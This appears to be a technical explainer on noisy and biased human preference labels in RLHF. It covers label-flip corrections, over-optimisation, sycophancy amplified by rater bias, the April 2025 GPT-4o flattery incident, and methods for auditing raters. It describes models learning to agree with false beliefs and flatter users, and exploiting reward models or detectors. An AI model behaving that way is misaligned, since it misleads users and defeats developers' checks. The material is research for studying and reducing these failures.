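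The method assumes that the flip rate is known and the same for every pair. The developer may not be able to estimate it from preference labels alone, since a 90% preference with 20% flips produces the same labels as a 74% preference with none. If the true flip rate is 20% but the developer sets e to 0.1, the corrected loss recovers a preference of (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80% instead of 90%. If they set e to 0.3, the result is (0.74 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 110%, which is impossible, and the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows.

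Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a model trained to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels themselves, so they knew the rate. The reviews' average score from a sentiment classifier was 0.78 after training with an ordinary reward model, 0.94 with a corrected one, and 0.99 with unflipped labels.

The researchers did not know the flip rate for HH-RLHF, so they tried four values and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on test labels. In that test, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, the correction did better than ordinary DPO. The 0.1 value is a training setting, not a measurement of how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong.

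A common alternative, *label smoothing*, adds a little of the opposite loss instead of subtracting it:

(1 − e) × L(A) + e × L(B)

Label smoothing shrinks the reward gaps further. If random flips have already reduced a preference from 90% to 74%, smoothing with e = 0.2 would reduce it to 64%. Smoothing can still help by keeping a reward model from becoming too confident about individual labels, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that it improved performance.

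### When the flip rate varies between pairs

Raters are unlikely to make errors equally often on every pair, since long or difficult answers take more effort to compare. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. A small statistical model predicts it from the answers' length, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their scores are. For a pair with flip rate ε, the loss is

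−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the model being trained gives to the recorded winner. This applies the flip formula to the model's own prediction. Training alternates between improving the flip-rate estimates and improving the language model.

This loss reduces the effect of a label that is unlikely under the language model. If ε is 0.2 and the model gives the recorded winner only a 27% chance, the label has about 45% of its usual effect, whereas the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues would increase its effect. At ε = 0.5, the label has no effect, and above that it counts as evidence for the other answer.

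Xu and colleagues tested their method on flips they had simulated using the same kinds of features. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback and measured how often it favoured the right answer in unflipped test pairs.

| Method | Accuracy with 20% flips | Accuracy with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Label smoothing | 75.2% | 65.7% |
| Correction with a uniform flip rate | 74.0% | 64.0% |
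| Flip rate estimated for each pair | 78.8% | 78.9% |

These flips were probably easier to correct than human errors. The simulation reversed a label whenever its predicted flip rate passed a threshold, so pairs with the same features were always treated the same way. A model can learn that pattern, but not which labels a distracted rater clicked by mistake. Xu and colleagues did make the task harder by letting their method use only length to predict the flips.

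The method also can't represent raters' tendency to choose the longer answer, because its length features are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference in their lengths, and neither records which answer is longer. It can learn that labels on long pairs are unreliable.

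## What happens when a bias shared by raters is optimised

Random inconsistency among raters shrinks the score gaps that a reward model learns, but a bias they share creates new ones. Suppose users state a false belief, and 55% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of that 55% but would not remove the bias.

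Majority voting can strengthen the bias. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of picking the agreeing answer in every pair, a majority of nine picks it 62% of the time. Random errors weaken the bias. If 20% of labels flip at random, 55% becomes 53%. A developer who removes the random errors but leaves the bias will therefore train a reward model that favours agreement more strongly, although it will also learn raters' sound preferences better.

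### How training enlarges a small preference

Extended from two answers to all possible answers, the theoretical optimum for RLHF is

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the starting and trained models' probabilities of giving answer y, and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A 55% preference corresponds to a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, the trained model agrees about 76% of the time.

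The table shows how the result depends on the penalty and on the size of the bias, always starting from 30%.

| β | Raters prefer agreement 52% of the time | 55% | 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 34% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 39% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 54% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 76% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 96% | 99.8% |

The 52% and 59% columns match the lowest and highest preferences for agreement in the three datasets discussed earlier, with ties excluded. Much of the agreement in those datasets was deserved, so the table does not predict how a model trained on them would behave.

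The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the 55% exactly, that every agreeing answer scores 0.20 more than every correction, and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data, and training usually stops short of the optimum.

The same formula also strengthens good preferences. If raters value accuracy enough to choose the correction 60% of the time, the gap is −0.41. With β = 0.1, agreement with the false belief falls from 30% to less than 1%. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic depends on which kind of answer gets the higher reward.

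### When agreement rises and when it falls

Shapira and colleagues work out this condition without assuming that all agreeing answers get the same score. In their idealised setting, training makes a model agree with a false belief more often exactly when

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

Each average weights answers by how often the starting model gives them, so if that model almost never gives answers that agree with the belief, training has little to amplify.

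When the penalty is strong, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition reduces to comparing average scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model can represent raters' choices exactly, the gap between those averages has the same sign as raters' bias, measured as the average log-odds of preferring agreement. If raters are biased towards agreement by this measure, a small amount of training then makes the model more sycophantic.

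If the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the theorem requires the bias to exceed a margin that depends on the fitting error. Suppose the actual and predicted preference probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%. An average error of one percentage point gives a margin of 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.11, so a bias of 0.20 is large enough. An error of two points doubles the margin to 0.22, and the theorem no longer guarantees the result for that bias.

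This condition matters because preferences can go in a circle. In one of the paper's constructed examples, raters prefer answer C to B, B to D, and D to C. Giving each answer a single score can't reproduce those choices. The raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward model scores correction slightly higher.

Stronger optimisation can also turn an increase in agreement into a decrease. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the rest, which are excellent, score 3. Corrections average 0.3, so weaker optimisation (β = 2) raises agreement from 30% to 34%. Stronger optimisation (β = 0.5) gives the excellent corrections enough weight to reduce agreement to 7%.

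If the two kinds of answer swap scores, agreement falls to 26% and then rises to 71%. This could happen if most agreeing answers are weak but a few are as persuasive as the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

To test how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

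The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. This is partly an almost automatic result, since selecting by a score that favours agreement tends to select agreement. The result is still useful evidence because the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model.

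The experiment does not show that human raters caused the gaps. It used reward models that were already trained, and these could have learned to favour agreement from human labels, AI labels or fitting errors. The researchers also told the model whether to agree or correct, so its answers may differ from its usual ones.

### A penalty for agreement

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

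penalty = β × log(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers / average over correcting answers)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the example with a 55% preference, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the gap. The paper proves that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, this correction gives the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. A developer could also use one average penalty for all prompts with false beliefs instead of calculating one for each.

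The correction stops agreement from rising but does not reduce the agreement that was already there. In the example, the model would still agree with the false belief 30% of the time. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, including when an answer only implies it. If the detector makes errors, the model may learn to give answers that the detector misclassifies.

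Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty they propose. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. It remains untested whether the proposed penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than simpler penalties do.

### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

A reward model can mislead training even when the labels contain no errors, because it learns from a limited number of examples. As training pushes the language model towards higher-scoring answers, it may produce answers that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

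Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without human raters. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores and used them to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised language models against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the true score rose at first and then fell.

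They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. With d as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two formulas. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000.

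More labels raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from that model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Independent random errors in the scores are not enough to explain the fall in quality. If scores equal true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the variance of true quality, then on average 80% of any increase in score reflects higher quality, so quality keeps rising as the score is optimised. For quality to fall, the errors must have some other pattern, such as growing larger among unusual answers.

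Shared bias is a separate problem because it affects the standard a developer uses to check the model. In this experiment, the large reward model defined the true quality of an answer, so the researchers could see when quality fell. A developer who checks with new human raters would see only whether those raters approve. If they share the original raters' bias, their approval may keep rising while the answers get worse.

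Later research found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, even though they use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

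Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much additional labels can help. In their theoretical model, the improvement in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labelled pairs, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. More labels cannot raise this limit when K is the smaller term, and allowing more optimisation cannot raise it when the logarithm is smaller.

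To test this, Aouad and colleagues again treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 pairs. The highest true score grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of pairs, which increases by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowdown. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. They leave tests with human preferences and with full training of a language model to future work.

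### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which people's approval may have made a widely used model more sycophantic. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

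OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

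OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 lower than corrections, while user ratings score them 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the combined gap is −0.14, and training reduces agreement. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the gap becomes +0.02, and training increases agreement slightly. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

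The ratings also differ from ordinary preference labels. Users choose whether to rate, and they rate one reply to their own message instead of comparing two. The person rating a flattering reply is therefore the person it flatters. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that labels are more biased when they come from the person who wrote the prompt would apply here, although the incident does not test it.

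OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rewarded flattery during training, they could reward it again in the trial, so a good result was weak evidence that the update was safe.

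Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good.

These accounts explain the decision to release the update better than they explain the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change may have contributed. It thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift, but reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, an outside commentary, also found the release decision better explained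 than the origin of the behaviour, and noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it could not show which of them was responsible. The incident makes it plausible that optimising for user approval increases sycophancy, but it was not a controlled test.

### Models that were sycophantic before preference training

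If raters' bias were the main source of sycophancy, preference training should make models much more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues tested this with the SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 model families, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. They tested each model after its initial training on text, after it had learned to imitate example answers, and after preference training.

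They used three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objected. The second measured how often it sided with a user who had described their views. A score of 50% on this test is neutral. The third measured social sycophancy in advice, such as validating the user or avoiding direct guidance. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

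| Test | Model | After initial training | After imitation | After preference training | Change from preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
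| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

In every comparison, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The average change across all nine was +0.3 points. This is strong evidence that preference training did not create most of the sycophancy in these models.

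Other training stages had larger effects than preference training. Imitation training raised social sycophancy by 27 to 35 points. OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in a later stage that rewarded verifiable answers, which was more than preference training added in any comparison.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the largest increase, because a score that is already high has little room to rise. Tülu 3 sided with users' opinions 84.8% of the time before preference training, so the ratio of the earlier score to the later one could not have been lower than 84.8%. Preference training nearly halved the share of answers that did not side with the user, from 15.2% to 8.0%. This limit does not affect the comparisons in which sycophancy fell.

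The mixed results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, under which training can reduce agreement when the reward favours correction. But the results are evidence against the assumption that raters' bias dominates whenever a developer trains on preferences.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly training texts produced it. The average was similar for imitation and preference data in two of the three model families. But developers had used between 7 and 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all imitation data.

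These averages are a poor guide to the effect of preference training, which depends on the difference between chosen and rejected answers. On average, the chosen answers showed more of the sycophancy pattern in all three families. This suggests the preference data favoured sycophancy somewhat, even though the models often did not become more sycophantic. The measure may also pick up tone, since the highest-scoring datasets often contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased".

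How far these results apply to human raters depends on who judged the preference pairs. Yang and colleagues treat each model's preference data as a single stage and do not separate human judgements from AI judgements. If AI judges chose the preferred answers, the small changes reflect those judges' biases, including any they learned from people, and provide little direct evidence about human raters.

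Preferences may also have influenced the imitation stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of the example answers. A model that imitates those answers could pick up sycophancy that came from human labels. The researchers could not trace this influence because the details of the leading models' training are not public.

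The researchers scored one separate dataset of human preferences and found less of the sycophancy pattern in it than in the imitation or preference data. But that score measures the texts as a whole, so it does not show whether people preferred the more sycophantic answer in each pair.

A more direct test would begin with a model that had learned only from answers written by people. Researchers would train two copies of it on the same human preference labels, but remove the pairs in which raters preferred agreement with a false belief from one copy's data, and an equal number of random pairs from the other's to keep the amount of data equal. A difference in sycophancy between the copies would show how much the labels favouring agreement with false beliefs contributed.

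## Ways to measure and improve the reliability of labels

Random inconsistency and shared bias need different remedies, so a developer should find out how much of each is present before paying for a remedy. Mixing some test items into ordinary labelling work gives a rough estimate.

### An audit hidden in ordinary work

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items a second time. The repeat should come in a later session if possible, and otherwise after at least 20 other items, so that raters are less likely to remember their first answer. In their example, 10,000 labels cost $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250.

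When raters compare two answers, half of the repeats should show the answers in the opposite order. Suppose raters decide a share h of pairs purely by position, always picking the same side, and repeat their preference on a share a of the rest. Then

agreement in the same order = h + (1 − h)a

agreement in the opposite order = (1 − h)a

and the difference is h. If raters agree with themselves on 80% of pairs in the same order but only 68% in the opposite order, position decided about 12% of their labels.

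To test for framing, a developer can ask half the raters which answer is more helpful and the other half which answer helps the user more. If the two groups' votes differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is shifting votes in a common direction. Both versions must mean the same thing, so Ghafouri and colleagues reject pairing "Is this response accurate?" with "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second adds a requirement. They propose rewording 10% to 15% of the items and estimate that writing 1,000 such pairs might take two to four hours. That is less than 15 seconds per pair, which seems far too little time to check that the meanings match.

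Developers can use items with known answers, called *golden questions*, to check labels against the truth rather than against other labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to use them to monitor raters and motivate careful work. An easy item only shows whether a rater is paying attention. An item that includes a polished answer with a broken link, or an answer that endorses a user's false belief, can also reveal a bias that raters share, but developers must already suspect the bias to write the item.

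| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same order, after a delay | Random inconsistency | Any bias that affects both labels |
| Same pair, opposite order | Habits of picking one side | Preferences for length, confidence or flattery |
| Reworded question, separate groups | Wording that pushes raters one way | Wording effects that cancel out, and biases common to both versions |
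| Known answer | Carelessness, and any shared error built into the items | Errors nobody thought to include, and matters of taste |

If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, all of these checks can miss the difference, because both raters may answer consistently. For the most thorough audits, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria.

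Testing the finished reward model is a poor way to check the labels. Wu's statistical tests could detect that 10% of labels had been reversed, but they required either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers seldom have either.

### What a small repeat sample can show

If n repeats are independent and raters agree with themselves at a rate a, the 95% margin of error is roughly

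1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

At 75% agreement, this gives the following margins.

| Repeats | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±19 points |
| 75 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±5 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |

A few hundred repeated pairs are enough to estimate how consistent raters are across a project, but 20 are too few to judge one rater. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a reliable estimate needs 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which seems too low. If a developer dropped anyone who matched their earlier choice on fewer than 12 of 20 pairs, they would wrongly drop about 4% of raters whose true match rate is 75% and keep 25% of those who guess at random.

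Clear pairs are better than close ones for screening raters, because even careful raters often fail to repeat their choices on close pairs. If a careful rater picks the favoured answer in a close pair 60% of the time, they will repeat their choice on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of such pairs, compared with 50% for someone guessing. If they pick the favoured answer in a clear pair 90% of the time, they will repeat their choice on 82%. A random sample of pairs is better for describing the dataset. A developer can estimate which pairs are clear from a reward model's predicted probabilities, as *How Humans Help LLMs* does in its experiments, after correcting the model's overconfidence.

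Spreading the repeats over more raters also reduces the margin of error. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of just 0.01, the margin for 500 repeats is about 5.4 points with five raters and 4.1 points with 25.

### Changing the task or the number of raters

Some direct evidence supports giving raters better instructions and tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes an experiment where the same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines and notes on what each task required, the gain was 1.1 points. Adding search engines and AI models raised it to 3.2 points. The experiment did not separate the effect of search from that of AI help, and the raters labelled different pairs in each condition.

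The evidence for training raters is weaker. Agreement rose with practice in the Google pilot, and people in the driving game learned to apply a simple rule. But training can also teach everyone the same mistake, so a developer should check the results with golden questions as well as agreement. There is little evidence yet on whether extra time or expert raters help.

An "about the same" option lets raters avoid inventing a preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties in Chatbot Arena votes are most common between models that are nearly level, where the median tie rate is 21.1%. This suggests that voters often use the option sensibly. Developers should keep the ties when they analyse the votes. If 40 people choose A, 30 choose B and 30 call a tie, A's share is 57% when ties are excluded but 55% when each tie counts as half a vote for each side.

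Some raters may declare ties too often. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts compare the aesthetic quality of items, and their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality, although these experts may also have had less conventional taste.

Asking raters how strong each preference is can help a developer decide how much weight to give each label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded its slight preferences as unstable, but they probably still contained useful information. If all pairs are equally hard, the approximate information per label used earlier, (1 − 2e)², equals 2a − 1, where a is the retest agreement rate. The 291 strong preferences, with a rate of 73.9%, then carry as much information as 139 error-free labels, and the 382 slight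 ones, with a rate of 58.6%, as much as 66. Discarding the slight preferences would therefore lose about a third of the information. The retest was too small to make these figures precise, but they support giving slight preferences less weight rather than removing them.

Collecting several labels per pair helps less when raters make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of about five raters was right 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Raters must therefore often have been wrong about the same sentences, either because those sentences were hard to check or because they misled people in the same way.

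### Rubrics

People tend to agree more when a rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of criteria. The rubric can also show which qualities a reward model has learned to reward.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used an AI model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI model scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum:

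reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

Researchers chose the weights that best predicted how three open models ranked answers when guided by a constitution. With Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could find this weight and change it, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference for sycophancy without anyone noticing.

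Suppose answer A scores 3.0 for accuracy and 4 for sycophancy, while answer B scores 3.5 and 0. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and sycophancy a weight of +0.2, A gets a reward of 3.8 and B gets 3.5. Changing the sycophancy weight to −0.2, which requires no new labels, reduces A's reward to 2.2 and leaves B's unchanged.

The grader scored sycophancy by comparing an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. Agreement didn't count as sycophantic if the model would have agreed without seeing that opinion. This avoids much of the difficulty of separating deserved from undeserved agreement, and unlike Shapira and colleagues' correction, it doesn't require a list of false beliefs.

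The researchers then trained models with different penalties for sycophancy. They asked each model to rate the same piece of writing twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, although the training examples for this task were poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the AI scores were imprecise.

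In another test, the researchers changed preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the trained models, while rubric-based ones passed on little. The rubric covered whether a response treated people differently by gender but not which gender it favoured, so the rubric-based models had no direct way to reward the stereotype.

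These results show that a rubric can expose and reduce a bias in preference judgements, but the judgements came from AI models, not human raters. The AI grader may have its own biases, and the rubric does not control any behaviour it omits. The models also learned by imitating the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set. Under reinforcement learning, a model could find new answers that exploit the grader's mistakes.

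*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some evidence that rubrics can also describe human choices. Its reward model, which weighted about a dozen criteria to fit people's strong preferences, correctly predicted 72.8% of such preferences in a test, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without a rubric. The test used only 291 choices, but they came from participants who were not in the training data.

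### Critiques and other AI help

Raters could use an AI model to find errors they would otherwise miss. But they might also accept the model's mistakes, which would introduce a new shared bias if they all used the same model.

Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, more often than people were. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

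When raters saw the AI assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on the assistant too much. When it showed them only search results and quotations from sources, they did better if its verdict was right and no worse if it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies raters with this evidence were right on about 85% of the doubtful sentences. The figures with and without assistance may come from different groups of raters, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

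As raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only on new raters could keep using it after it starts lowering the accuracy of experienced ones.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how often people adopt an AI model's mistakes. On questions where the model had low confidence, participants saw its two most likely answers. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion. Of those, 22% were correct, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes right. The assistance therefore didn't lower accuracy overall, but it led many people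 to the same wrong answers.

People may over-rely on a written critique, as they do on an explanation with a verdict, because a critique is closer to that than to a list of sources. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an AI model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critique that quotes the sentence it disputes and links to a source would give raters something to check. Debate is the better-tested remedy for over-reliance, and it also gives each side an opponent.

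None of these experiments measured whether assistance improves ordinary preference labels. Fact-checking has right answers, so researchers can count the errors an assistant introduces. If a critique persuades raters that a poem is too sentimental, they may agree more with one another without their labels becoming more valid.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Dropping unreliable raters, which seems simpler than improving everyone's work, can change a dataset's labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms dataset changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives a lower figure of 11.3%. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 as a verdict of harmful. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels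 drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% appears to add the two counts (28 of 150), although the second count comes from removing the more consistent raters.

The choice of prompts also makes changes more likely. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed 64% of the prompts in *PluriHarms* to fall near the middle of the harm scale. The less consistent raters scored prompts 13 points lower on average, and a difference of that size can easily move a borderline prompt across the threshold. A dataset of clearer cases would probably have fewer changes.

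It is doubtful whether these raters were unreliable at all, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure inconsistency with repeats. They grouped the prompts by type of harm and calculated, for each rater,

inconsistency = variance of scores within a group / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within a type of harm as among randomly chosen prompts. But prompts about the same type of harm can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices those differences can appear inconsistent by this measure even if their scores would not change on a retest.

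The formula compares each rater's scores with that rater's own usual variation, so someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 does not automatically look consistent. But a strict rater can have an advantage. Suppose 100 of the 150 prompts belong to some type of harm and 50 belong to none.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts with no type of harm | All 0 | All 0 |
| 100 prompts with a type of harm | All 100 | In each group, 100 for the worse half and 0 for the rest |
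| Average score | 67 | 33 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | About 1.1 |

Even if both raters repeated every score perfectly, the filter would keep the strict one and remove the lenient one. If real raters resemble these two, the measure would make lenient raters look inconsistent even when they are consistent. This could explain some of the negative correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average harm score.

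Some evidence suggests that raters' views differ. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Since they also barely predicted inconsistency, the filter probably does not single out one demographic group. It could still remove a point of view that people in many groups share.

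Asking all the raters to score the same prompts again would help show whether the filter removes unreliable raters or raters with different views. If the raters it removes repeat their scores as often as the raters it keeps, it is removing different views. If those raters repeat their scores less often, giving their labels less weight might be reasonable. Inconsistency varied continuously across raters, so there was no obvious cutoff.

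Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Even if filtering made the model better at predicting the remaining raters' labels, the reason might only be that the model had fewer views to predict. A fairer test would also use golden questions and labels from people the filter had not selected.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI judges are cheap and often agree with each other. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 pairs of answers and found that human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, while AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and AI judges was mostly close to 80% and reached 90.33% in one comparison. AI judges may agree more often because they are more accurate, or because they share biases from similar training.

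*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured AI judges' consistency separately from their agreement with people. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two AI judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
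| Average score compared with people's | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more consistent AI judge agreed less with people. The two judges also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with people, so their agreement would have been a misleading sign of quality.

This result clearly shows that consistency does not guarantee agreement with people, but it is a poor guide to how good AI judges are now. Both judges were small, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a far weaker model than those in current use. The human scores were also unusual, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of people, far above the level of agreement in most preference projects. Perhaps many of the answers were so obviously bad that people had little to disagree about.

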